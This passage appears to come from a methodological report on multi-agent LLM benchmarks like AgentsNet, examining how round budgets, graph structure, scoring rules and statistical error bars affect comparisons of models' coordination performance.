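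Rachmut and colleagues also used 2D + 1 rounds for colouring, matching and vertex cover. On a 16-agent graph with a diameter of 4, this gave their agents 9 rounds, while the original benchmark allows 6, so scores from the two studies are not directly comparable, even for the same task, size and graph family. The perfect score of their ordinary code shows only that the tasks are solvable in 2D + 1 rounds. A designer who keeps the 6-round budget should run the code again with that limit.

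### When the budget exceeds the diameter

Agents can gather the whole graph in D rounds, where D is the graph's diameter. Success on colouring with D or more rounds therefore does not show that the agents used a local algorithm, since they may have gathered the whole graph and then worked out a colouring from it.

How often this applies to AgentsNet depends on the diameters of its graphs. Grötschla and colleagues published a dataset of 117 graphs, nine more than their reported experiments account for. It lists each graph's generator and size but not its diameter, which anyone with the files can compute in seconds. Even without the files, the way the graphs are built puts some limits on their diameters.

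| Agents | Rounds for colouring, matching and vertex cover | Largest diameter of any connected graph | Largest diameter of a Delaunay graph | Diameter of a plain ring | Diameter of a ring with four neighbours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 (all joined) |
| 8 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 16 | 6 | 15 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

Removing a single agent never disconnects a Delaunay graph, so between two agents at distance D there must be at least two agents at every intermediate distance. The graph therefore has at least 2 + 2(D − 1) = 2D agents, so D is at most n/2. The same limit holds for preferential-attachment graphs in which each new agent is added with two edges. The last column describes a small-world graph with four neighbours per agent before any edges are reconnected. Reconnecting edges usually shortens the paths.

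All nine 4-agent graphs therefore allow full gathering, and so do the 8-agent Delaunay graphs. For 16 agents, the limits allow exceptions, but large diameters require long, thin graphs, which these generators rarely produce. With the settings in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, most 16-agent graphs would probably have a diameter of 3 or 4, well within the 6 rounds allowed. At these sizes, agents can thus almost always solve tasks classified as local in theory by gathering information from the whole graph.

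A plain ring of 16 agents is different because its diameter is 8. After 6 rounds, an agent can have received the records of six agents on each side, which with its own makes 13 of the 16. Those records also give it the name of the next agent on each side, but it cannot know the name of the agent directly opposite.

The agents can still colour the ring with three colours by following a local rule. Each agent waits until every neighbour with an alphabetically earlier name has chosen, then takes the lowest free colour and announces it. An agent whose name comes before both its neighbours' names chooses immediately. The rule needs more than 6 rounds only if eight agents in a row are in alphabetical order. There are 32 possible rows (16 starting points and two directions), and each is in order with probability 1/8!, or 1 in 40,320. The chance that the agents run out of rounds is therefore at most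 1 in 1,260.

A ring of 32 agents gives a clearer test. In 6 rounds an agent still receives only 13 of the 32 records, while the rule fails to finish in at most one in 630 random arrangements. A useful budget for testing local coordination is more rounds than a local rule needs but fewer than the diameter.

Leader election on the 16-agent ring shows why agreement tasks need a round budget tied to D. Suppose each agent answers "Yes" unless it has seen an alphabetically earlier name. After 6 rounds, each agent has seen every name except that of the agent opposite. If the two alphabetically first agents sit opposite each other, which happens in 1 of 15 arrangements, both answer "Yes" and the rule elects two leaders. Even capable agents would therefore sometimes fail with a 6-round budget.

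### Four agents who all see each other

The complete network of Douglas, Stephen, Jeremy and Danielle, from the small-world family, is at the other extreme. As explained earlier, these agents can use alphabetical order to elect a leader without messages, and they could use it to solve the other four tasks too.

| Agent | Rank | Colouring | Matching | Vertex cover | Leader election | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
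| Danielle | 1 | Group 1 | Douglas | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Douglas | 2 | Group 2 | Danielle | Yes | No | 0 |
| Jeremy | 3 | Group 3 | Stephen | Yes | No | 0 |
| Stephen | 4 | Group 4 | Jeremy | No | No | 0 |

The colouring works because four groups are available, one for each rank. For vertex cover, the rule leaves out the last agent.

All of this depends on a shared convention. If Danielle pairs the first agent with the second while Douglas pairs the first with the last, Danielle names Douglas and Douglas names Jeremy, and the matching fails. Vertex cover also involves some guesswork. An agent with three neighbours can tell that it is joined to everyone, but not whether the other three are joined to each other. The rule assumes that they are, which is correct on this graph.

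Complete networks are probably common among the 4-agent graphs. If the small-world setting is four neighbours per agent, every small-world graph of this size is complete, because each agent has only three others to connect to. A Delaunay graph of four points is complete when one point falls inside the triangle formed by the other three. If the points are placed uniformly at random in a square, the probability of this is 11/36. A designer who wants every instance to require messages could discard these graphs or use names that agents learn only by asking.

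### From 20 to 100 agents

For their runs with 20 to 100 agents, Grötschla and colleagues used 81 graphs, only one model (Gemini 2.0 Flash), and 2D + 1 rounds for every task. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agents solved the task, at five of the nine sizes.

| Task | 20 agents | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 85 | 56 | 52 | 33 | 15 |
| Leader election | 56 | 33 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
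| Matching | 37 | 30 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Colouring | 33 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Vertex cover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over the tasks, the score falls from 42 percent at 20 agents to about 4 percent at 100. The tasks differ, although Grötschla and colleagues describe the decline as smooth. Colouring is close to zero by 40 agents, while consensus stays above 50 percent up to 70. Vertex cover is at zero throughout, so it can't show the effect of network size. The task scores are all multiples of 1/27, which suggests 27 runs per score. If so, a task score of 4 percent represents one solved run and is not meaningfully different from zero.

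Grötschla and colleagues conclude that current models cannot yet maintain coherent global strategies as communication and memory demands grow. The results are compatible with that, at least for this model, but several things grow with the network. The next table compares preferential-attachment graphs of 16 and 100 agents in which each new agent links to two existing ones. The hub sizes are typical values (about 2√n), the diameters are plausible assumptions, and the conversation lengths assume, as before, 100 tokens per message and 300 tokens of reasoning per round.

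| | 16 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 28 | 196 |
| Neighbours of the largest hub | 8 | 20 |
| Diameter | 4 | 5 |
| Rounds (2D + 1) | 9 | 11 |
| Hub's conversation, without system prompt | 17,100 tokens | 47,300 tokens |
| Model calls per run | 160 | 1,200 |
| Answers that must all be right | 16 | 100 |

The change in the last row would lower a strict score even if each agent did as well as before. The hub's workload also nearly triples, and a mistake by a hub affects many neighbours. But the number of colours rises with the maximum degree, from 9 to 21, which makes the choice easier for an agent with two or three neighbours.

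Adding agents also affects each graph family differently. On Delaunay graphs, the diameter grows roughly with the square root of the number of agents, so the number of rounds and the length of conversations grow quickly. On the other two families, the diameter grows roughly with the logarithm, but preferential attachment also produces larger hubs as agents are added. The published figures average over the families. Reporting scores for each family separately would give a first hint of whether long paths or busy hubs lower scores more, and would need no new runs.

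### Changing distance while size stays fixed

One way to separate these causes is to keep the number of agents constant, as Kostromin and colleagues did by placing 25 agents on each of four graphs. Each agent holds a coded message that only one other agent can decode, and it must get the message to that agent and back through its neighbours. The benchmark assigns the decoders so that messages must travel as far as possible. The table gives the share of agents that succeeded when they used structured messages, averaged over three runs.

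| | Star | Bipartite | Ring | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter | 2 | 2 | 12 | 24 |
| Average distance to the decoder | 1.9 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Gemma4-31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

With the number of agents fixed, all four models did almost perfectly over short distances and worse over long ones, so performance can decline without an increase in network size. The chain has twice the diameter of the ring, but their average distances, derived from the benchmark's minimum numbers of model calls, are nearly the same. This may be why the two columns are fairly close.

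Small errors add up over long routes. On the ring, where a message and its reply take 24 steps, 57 percent of Qwen3.6-27B's agents succeeded, which is the rate expected if each step fails 2.3 percent of the time. The same error rate would give about 91 percent over the four steps typical of the star, but all 75 agents in the three star runs succeeded. Individual steps therefore seem to have failed more often on the ring. Traffic may be one reason, since an agent on the ring has to send at least 24 messages on average, while most agents on the star need to send only two. Distance and workload were both greater on the ring, and the degrees also differ, since the star's central agent has 24 neighbours.

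*Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* has a similar limitation. It derives its structures from shared AgentsNet graphs and keeps the agents and prompts the same, so differences between agents can't explain differences in performance. But a chain and a star differ in both path length and degree, so comparing them doesn't separate the effects of the two.

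### Equal degree, different path lengths

*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, July 2026) also fixes the degree. It uses eight graphs of 16 agents in which every agent has three neighbours, so each graph has 24 edges. The graphs differ in average path length, the mean distance between two agents, which ranges from 2.20 to 3.87.

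The lower average, 2.2, is the smallest possible. An agent with three neighbours can have at most six agents at distance 2, so at least six of the other 15 are at distance 3 or more. The average distance is therefore at least (3·1 + 6·2 + 6·3)/15 = 2.2. The graph with the shortest paths reaches this minimum, so its diameter is 3. A similar count shows that the graph with the longest paths has a diameter of at least 6.

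The task is a search game that Mason and Watts designed for people. A hidden landscape assigns a payoff between 0 and 100 to every point on a grid. In each of 15 rounds, all agents pick a point and then see their own past picks and payoffs and those of their three neighbours. They exchange no messages. For each of the eight graphs, He and colleagues ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on the same 60 landscapes.

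With the standard prompt, average path length had no clear effect on the payoff. Each additional step lowered the payoff by an estimated 0.41 points, with a standard error of 0.82. This seems to be because the agents chose the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 first picks, so they initially learned nothing new from their neighbours' results.

He and colleagues then added one sentence to the first-round prompt, asking agents to pick their first point at random. The effect of path length rose to 1.37 points per step (standard error 0.46), or about 2.3 points across the full range of the eight graphs. The added sentence raised the average payoff by 9.4 points, so a designer who compared two graphs under slightly different prompts could easily mistake the effect of the prompt for an effect of the graph.

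By the final round, path length no longer mattered under either prompt, because most agents had gathered around the same spot. A benchmark that scored only final answers would have missed the effect. Clustering and diameter rank the eight graphs in much the same order as average path length does, so the results don't show which of the three is responsible for the effect.

Hirota, Nadayanur Sathis Kanna and colleagues (2026), in *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels*, kept degrees equal in another way. They put 50 agents on a ring, joined each to its five or seven nearest agents on either side, and had them estimate a time of day. In each turn, an agent saw its neighbours' latest estimates and was told to average them with its own. For comparison, the researchers scrambled the graph by repeatedly replacing two edges, say A–B and C–D, with A–D and C–B, which leaves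 every agent with as many neighbours as before.

In all 20 ring trials with gpt-5-mini at low or medium reasoning effort, neighbours held similar times, but the group's times spanned the clock. All 25 main trials on scrambled graphs, which included other models, ended in agreement. The ring failures can't be due to too few turns, because the ring's diameter was 4 or 5 and most trials ran for 30 turns. A better explanation is that agents average their neighbours' times. If the times run evenly around the clock, each agent has as many neighbours ahead of it as behind, and their average is its own time, so no agent changes its time. Allowing more turns than the diameter lets agents gather all the information, but it doesn't help if their rule makes them stop changing their times before they agree.

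The starting estimates were already in order around the clock, which favoured this outcome. When Hirota and colleagues shuffled them, both medium-effort ring trials still ended in the same pattern. Two trials are too few to show how often it occurs.

### Experiments with people

Researchers met the same problem with human players. In 2006, Kearns, Suri and Montfort had people colour networks in which each person controlled one node. Grötschla and colleagues report that these players appeared to find preferential-attachment graphs harder than other kinds, but describe the graphs and tests as very limited. In 2010, Judd, Kearns and Vorobeychik tested both colouring and consensus and found that the effect of the network depended on the task. A difficulty ranking of graphs from one task may therefore not hold for another, and a benchmark that averages over tasks can hide opposite effects.

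In 2012, Mason and Watts had groups of 16 people play the search game on the eight equal-degree graphs, and groups on graphs with shorter paths scored higher. When He and colleagues reanalysed 232 of these games, they found that scores fell by 4.65 points per step of average path length. The size of this drop can't be compared with the result for language models because the landscapes were different, and its standard error was large (1.79, or 2.21 when they averaged the games on each graph first). People copied their neighbours in 54 percent of moves, compared with 77 percent for the models under the standard prompt and 86 percent with random starts. People also stayed more spread out, which gave the network longer to have an effect.

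### Varying one factor at a time

A designer can combine these methods by starting from a reference network and changing one property per comparison. A convenient reference network has 16 agents, three neighbours per agent and a diameter of 3. With a limit of 8 rounds, one run takes 144 model calls.

1. **Rounds.** Keep the graph and try budgets of 2, 3, 5 and 8 rounds. Each budget needs new runs, because the prompt gives agents the number of rounds and they may plan around it. If the score keeps rising above 3 rounds, the agents are using the extra time to negotiate or correct mistakes, since the information could already have crossed the network.
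2. **Distance.** Keep 16 agents with three neighbours and use graphs with longer paths. Run them once with 8 rounds and once with D + 5, which gives every graph the same spare time as the reference. A gap that disappears in the second set comes from a lack of time.
3. **Degree.** Keep 16 agents and a diameter of 3, but give everyone four or five neighbours. For colouring, offer six colours on all graphs, including the reference. Otherwise the number of colours rises with the degree.
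4. **Size.** Compare 8, 12 and 16 agents, all with three neighbours, a diameter of 3 and 8 rounds. This holds the number of messages per agent steady, though a full map still gets longer. The method stops at 22 agents, because no more than 1 + 3 + 6 + 12 can be within three steps of one another. With six neighbours and a diameter of 4 the limit is 937, which leaves plenty of room for networks of 100.
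5. **Arrangement.** Swap edges as Hirota and colleagues did, then keep only graphs with the same diameter as the original. What remains is mostly a difference in clustering.

Each comparison needs several graphs per setting, since a single graph may be unusual, and every model should run on the same graphs. The main comparison is also worth repeating with a second prompt, because in the search game one added sentence determined whether the graph appeared to matter.

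## Scoring answers and stating the uncertainty

At the end of a run, the checker has one answer from each agent. The benchmark's designer has to decide how much credit to give a nearly correct set of answers, and how many runs are needed to tell a real difference between two models from chance.

### Strict and soft scores

The AgentsNet results discussed so far are strict scores, which count only fully correct solutions. A soft score also gives credit for partly correct ones, and Grötschla and colleagues define one for each of the three tasks in which neighbours must avoid conflicts. In leader election and consensus a run can only pass or fail, so the soft and strict scores are the same.

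For colouring, the soft score is the share of edges that join two different groups:

edges without a clash / all edges.

The earlier five-agent example has edges P–Q, Q–R, Q–S, R–S and S–T. If P, Q, R, S and T choose groups 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, Q and S are the only neighbors in the same group. Four of the five edges connect agents in different groups, so the soft score is 0.8, while the strict score is 0. If S moves to group 4, both scores become 1.

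For matching, the soft score is

1 − I / n,

where n is the number of agents and I is the number of inconsistencies. An agent causes an inconsistency if it names a neighbour that does not name it back, names an agent that is not its neighbour, or answers "None" when one of its neighbours does too. If P and Q name each other and R, S and T all answer "None", the last three are at fault and the score is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. The definition could also mean counting pairs of neighbours who both answer "None". But four agents who are all neighbours form six such pairs, which would give 1 − 6/4 = −0.5, so counting agents makes more sense.

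For vertex cover, the soft score is

(covered edges / all edges) × (1 − N / C),

where C is the number of coordinators and N is the number of superfluous ones, whose neighbours are all coordinators too. In the run that Jeremy's last message spoiled, the only coordinator covered three of six edges, so the soft score is 0.5. Had all four agents been coordinators, every edge would have been covered, but every coordinator would have been superfluous and the score would have been 0. With no coordinators at all, the formula divides by zero, so the code needs a separate rule for that case.

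Grötschla and colleagues chose strict scores for their main results because partial correctness often does not show successful coordination. Most agents in a colouring may avoid clashes by luck, but only a fully valid colouring confirms that the agents resolved their conflicts. They add that random answers can get soft scores well above 50 percent, which leaves little room for real differences to show, and that soft scores cannot be compared across tasks.

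### What random answers score

The size of the chance score depends on the task and the graph. Take four agents who are all neighbours, with four groups to choose from. If they choose at random, the two agents on any edge pick the same group a quarter of the time, so the average soft score is 0.75. For the colouring to be fully valid, the second agent must avoid one group, the third two and the fourth three, which has a probability of

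3/4 × 2/4 × 1/4 = 0.094.

The same graph gives quite different results for the other tasks, if each agent picks each permitted answer with equal probability.

| Task | Fully correct by chance | Average soft score by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Colouring | 9.4% | 0.75 |
| Vertex cover | 25% | 0.69 |
| Matching | 1.2% | 0.29 |

A soft score of 0.75 is therefore a good result for matching on this graph but no better than chance for colouring.

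For colouring, the chance score also depends on the maximum degree, Δ. With Δ + 1 colours, random choices avoid a clash on a given edge with probability Δ/(Δ + 1). In the preferential-attachment networks described earlier, typical hubs have 8 neighbours with 16 agents and 20 with 100 agents, so random colourings would score 0.89 and 0.95 respectively. Without the number of colours, it is hard to judge a high soft score on a large network with hubs, such as the 0.98 that *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* seems to report for colouring.

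Some of the AgentsNet models did no better than chance by this measure. GPT-4.1 mini had a soft colouring score of 0.58, with a standard error of 0.03. Agents in any connected network of four or more have at least three groups to choose from, so random choices would score at least 0.67. On the actual graphs, the average chance score is probably about 0.8, close to the soft scores of Claude 3.5 Haiku (0.80), Llama 4 Scout (0.79) and Llama 4 Maverick (0.82). Copies of one model may score below chance because they tend to pick the same group, such as Group 1. The same tendency would help in consensus, where GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.99.

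A simple correction makes soft scores easier to read:

(soft score − chance score) / (1 − chance score).

After correcting for chance, random answers average 0 and perfect answers still score 1. The five-agent colouring with one clash drops from 0.8 to 0.2 because its chance score is 0.75. The chance score differs between graphs, so each graph needs its own correction.

### Why strict scores fall as networks grow

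Strict scoring has the opposite problem, because a single wrong answer among 100 counts as much as 100 wrong answers. If each of n agents is right with probability p, independently of the others, the network succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Each agent is right | 4 agents | 16 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 81% | 44% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 92% | 72% | 13% |
| 99% | 96% | 85% | 37% |
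| 99.9% | 99.6% | 98% | 90% |

Each row of the table shows success falling steeply as the network grows, although no agent gets worse. The last column shows how a steady improvement can look abrupt. As agents go from 95 to 99.9 percent reliable, 100-agent networks go from almost always failing to usually succeeding. Grötschla and colleagues published soft scores partly for this reason. They cite Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), who found that a discontinuous metric can often explain why abilities seem to emerge suddenly in language models.

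The formula gives a rough test of whether individual agents get less reliable in larger networks. If their reliability stays constant, the chance that a 40-agent network succeeds equals the chance that two separate 20-agent networks both succeed. The table compares the published results with predictions calculated from Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores with 20 agents (37 percent for matching, 33 for colouring and 85 for consensus).

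| Agents | Matching, predicted | Matching, measured | Colouring, predicted | Colouring, measured | Consensus, predicted | Consensus, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 14% | 30% | 11% | 4% | 72% | 56% |
| 60 | 5% | 11% | 4% | 0% | 61% | 52% |
| 80 | 2% | 4% | 1% | 0% | 52% | 33% |
| 100 | 1% | 0% | 0.4% | 4% | 44% | 15% |

Only the consensus scores clearly fall faster than they would if each agent's reliability stayed constant. Matching scores fall no faster than that prediction, and colouring scores differ from it by one or two runs out of 27. The collapse on matching and colouring is therefore weak evidence that larger networks made individual agents worse.

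The assumption of independence is only approximate, because one false message can mislead several agents at once, as Jeremy's did, and some networks are harder than others. Suppose agents are right 100 percent of the time in half of the networks and 96 percent in the other half. Their average is still 98 percent, but 51 percent of the 100-agent networks succeed instead of 13 percent. Inferring a typical agent's reliability from a strict score is therefore unsafe.

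Claude 3.7 Sonnet's colouring scores, 0.96 soft and 0.58 strict, are consistent with each other. Small-world graphs with up to four neighbours per agent have 6, 16 and 32 edges at the three AgentsNet sizes. If each edge independently avoided a clash 96 percent of the time, 78, 52 and 27 percent of colourings would be fully valid, an average of 52 percent, which is close to the measured 58. The strict score is the better guide if one clash would make the result unusable. A soft score corrected for chance is more informative for tracking progress on networks that almost never succeed completely.

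### How AgentsNet arrives at one number

AgentsNet has 45 cells, each a combination of task, network size and graph family. Each cell has three graphs, and each graph is run at least once. Grötschla and colleagues average the strict scores within each cell and then across cells, which gives all five tasks equal weight. The table shows the ranking as of mid-2025, with standard errors in brackets and separate averages for the two kinds of task.

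| Model | Overall | Colouring, matching and vertex cover | Leader election and consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 (0.02) | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.70 (0.02) | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.69 (0.02) | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 0.68 (0.02) | 0.48 | 0.99 |
| o4-mini | 0.53 (0.02) | 0.27 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.48 (0.02) | 0.28 | 0.77 |
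| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.45 (0.01) | 0.13 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.38 (0.02) | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.34 (0.02) | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.26 (0.02) | 0.13 | 0.44 |

The overall score estimates how often a model succeeds when the task, size and graph family are each chosen at random with equal probability. Few practical uses are likely to have that mix. The average also hides large differences between models. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash are only three points apart overall, but Gemini 2.0 Flash scored twice as high on the conflict tasks, while GPT-4.1 mini did much better on the agreement tasks. Although the tasks have equal weights, those that separate the models more have more influence on the ranking. Leader election separates them most, with scores from 0.19 to 1.00, and consensus, which agents can pass without messages, separates them least.

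*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) advises evaluators to identify the components of what they want to measure and to measure each one separately. The network brings together nine countries and the European Union, and its guidance is mainly for tests simpler than the ones covered here. If an overall score is still useful, a hierarchical model can estimate it together with the score for each component. HiBayES, software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), does this. The overall score then has a better error bar, but evaluators still have to decide whether the mix of tasks is right.

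### Error bars from three runs

A standard error estimates how far a measured score typically lies from the score a very large number of runs would give. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends calculating it by dividing the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of their number. With many independent scores, the range within 1.96 standard errors of the average contains the true value about 95 percent of the time. Grötschla and colleagues cite Miller and calculate a standard error for every cell, then combine the 45 values.

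The method gives poor results in a cell with only three runs. If all three succeed, the standard deviation and standard error are both zero. This happens 51 percent of the time (0.8³) when the true success rate is 0.8, and 86 percent of the time when it is 0.95. If the results are mixed, the standard error is 0.33. Averaged over many cells, the underestimates and overestimates roughly balance out if the code divides by N − 1 when it calculates the variance of N runs. If it divides by N, the standard errors for three runs are 18 percent too small. The published formula doesn't specify which divisor is used.

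When every cell is perfect, there is nothing to balance the zeros. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a published score of 1.00 with a standard error of 0.00 in both leader election and consensus. A Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927, avoids this false certainty. For a success rate p over n runs, with z = 1.96, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

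When all n runs succeed, the lower limit simplifies to n/(n + z²). For 27 successes in 27 runs the limit is 0.88, so that record is compatible with a true failure rate of one in eight. For three successes in three runs it is 0.44.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the alternatives on simulated benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies Miller's intervals when there are many questions.) Because they had set the true success rates, they could count how often each type of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the standard 95 percent intervals contained it only 92.5 percent of the time, and they did worse on smaller benchmarks. Wilson intervals performed well, as did a simple Bayesian method that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely and updates on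 the results. For 27 successes in 27 runs, the Bayesian method also gives a lower limit of 0.88.

Berdoz and colleagues use Wilson intervals for their consensus game, and with only 25 runs these are wide. If 15 runs succeed, the interval is 41 to 77 percent. Pooling configurations narrows the intervals, but the total number of runs is uncertain. If each group size had 200 runs, the fall in the success rate between 4 and 16 agents is 2.7 standard errors. If each had 100, it is only 1.9, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

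### Several runs on the same graph

Some AgentsNet cells must have had more than three runs. With exactly three runs in each of the nine cells, every task score would be a multiple of 1/27, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.62 on colouring, which falls between 16/27 (0.59) and 17/27 (0.63). Each cell has only three graphs, so the extra runs repeated some of them.

The published formula treats all runs in a cell as independent, but runs on the same graph share its difficulty. Suppose a model runs five times on each of three graphs, succeeding every time on two and never on the third. Treating the 15 results as independent gives a standard error of 0.13. Using one average per graph gives 0.33, because the evidence comes from only three graphs. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers this way, so the AgentsNet error bars may be too small wherever graphs differ in difficulty.

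The right standard error depends on the question. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of a 2026 report by the American standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the exact items in a test) from generalised accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar items). In the example, the five identical results per graph suggest that the model's success rate on those three graphs is close to two thirds, but they give very little information about other graphs from the same family. The larger standard error is therefore needed for a claim about small-world networks in general, but not for one about the 27 published graphs.

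### Which gaps between models survive

Two models' scores differ by more than chance can easily explain if the gap is at least 1.96 times its standard error. When the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is

√(SE_A² + SE_B²).

The table applies this to neighbouring models in the AgentsNet ranking. The gaps and their standard errors are calculated from the individual task scores to reduce rounding errors.

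| Higher model | Lower model | Gap in points | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.8 | 3.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | o4-mini | 14.8 | 5.4 |
| o4-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.6 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1 mini | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 4 Maverick | 7.2 | 3.0 |
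| Llama 4 Maverick | Llama 4 Scout | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8.2 | 2.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead is statistically significant, and the next three models are effectively tied. The gap between o4-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash is borderline. With nine comparisons, there is a greater chance that at least one will pass the threshold of 1.96 standard errors by luck, and a standard correction raises that threshold to about 2.8. The gaps of 2.9 or more still pass, some only narrowly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet would fall below 1.96 if the true standard errors were more than 1.6 times the published ones.

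The models all ran on the same graphs, so a better comparison is possible. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question, which here means graph by graph. If both find the same graphs hard, much of the variation cancels out. Suppose models A and B each run once on 27 graphs, with these results:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 12 graphs | 6 graphs |
| A fails | 1 graph | 8 graphs |

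A solves 18 graphs and B solves 13, a gap of 18.5 points. If the calculation ignores which graphs each model solved, the standard error is 13.5 points and the gap is 1.4 standard errors. A graph-by-graph comparison scores each graph +1 if only A solves it, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The standard error of the average difference is then 9.3 points, and the gap is 2.0 standard errors.

That just passes the usual threshold, but the evidence comes entirely from the seven graphs on which the models differed. If the models were equally good, each of these graphs would be as likely to favour A as B, and 16 of the 128 possible outcomes, or 12.5 percent, would be a split of 6–1 or more in either direction. With so few graphs, this exact calculation is more reliable than the standard error. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual intervals for paired comparisons performed badly on small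 samples, and they recommend a Bayesian version.

The published AgentsNet table has only averages, so neither method can be used with it. Anyone could make the comparison with a file that listed each run's model, task and graph, and whether the run succeeded.

### How many graphs a comparison needs

A designer can estimate the necessary number of graphs before running anything. Miller's formula for a paired comparison is

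G = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ².

Here G is the number of graphs, K is the number of runs of each model on each graph, and δ is the smallest gap between the models worth detecting. The terms σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each model's results vary between runs on the same graph, and ω² measures how much the true gap varies from graph to graph. The factor 7.85 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of size δ, with a 5 percent risk of reporting a gap when there is none.

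Suppose each model's true success rates on the graphs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two models' rates have a correlation of 0.5. Then σ_A² and σ_B² are both 1/6, and ω² is 1/12. (Miller gets 1/9 for ω² in the same example, but 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12.) The table shows what these values imply for a single task.

| Gap to detect | Graphs, one run each | Graphs, four runs each | Total runs per model with four runs each |
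|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 37 | 15 | 60 |
| 20 points | 82 | 33 | 132 |
| 10 points | 328 | 131 | 524 |
| 5 points | 1,309 | 524 | 2,096 |

With 27 graphs and one run on each, a benchmark can be expected to detect only gaps of about 35 points or more between two models' scores. Detecting a gap of 10 points takes 328 runs per model, which is 36,736 model calls for colouring with 16 agents. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many runs.

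Repeating runs on the same graph averages out the luck of individual runs but not the differences between graphs. Under the same assumptions, a single model's score has a standard error of 9.6 points with one run on each of 27 graphs. Running each of those graphs four times, for 108 runs in total, lowers it to 6.8 points, while running 108 different graphs once each lowers it to 4.8. In many benchmarks people have to write each new question, but a graph generator can produce new graphs with almost no effort. Most runs should therefore go to new graphs. A few repeats are still worthwhile, since without them a designer cannot tell an unreliable model from a hard set of graphs.

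Grötschla and colleagues report no separate figures for repeated runs of AgentsNet, so it is unknown how much luck affects the scores. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, most tasks had the same result every time. Over eight runs on each of 128 tasks, the agent always failed 83, always solved 10, and had mixed results on the other 35. Networks of agents may be less consistent, since a chance difference in one message can change what all the other agents do.

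Other benchmarks face similar sample-size problems:

- Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, estimated how reliably models solve a problem over many attempts. With 30 competition problems and five attempts at each, their 95 percent intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. AgentsNet has 27 graphs per task.
- *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives the number of complete benchmark runs per agent for a typical amount of random variation. Detecting an improvement of 2 points takes about 9 runs, and detecting 1 point takes 36.
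- *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) collects the margins that nine papers reported for methods of improving agents. The median was 3.4 points. Confirming a gap of that size takes 5 to 23 independent runs per method, depending on the benchmark.

### What more graphs cannot settle

All these error bars describe a model under one set of prompts and rules. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, examined how much that restriction matters, using results from 22 agent benchmarks. They call the software around a model its scaffold. In AgentsNet, this corresponds to the system prompt, the message format and the program that delivers messages. For the reliability of a model ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1, they use the formula

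M / (M + T/t + S/s + E/(t·s)).

M is the variation in scores due to lasting differences between models. T is the variation due to different tasks being hard for different models, and S is the variation due to scaffolds suiting some models better than others. E is the remaining noise, t is the number of tasks and s is the number of scaffolds. As t grows, T/t and E/(t·s) shrink towards zero, but S/s stays the same.

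Hardy and colleagues found that the benchmarks ranked fixed combinations of model and scaffold with high reliability (0.935 to 0.994). Reliability was lower for the models themselves (0.148 to 0.841), and even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised it by at most 0.097.

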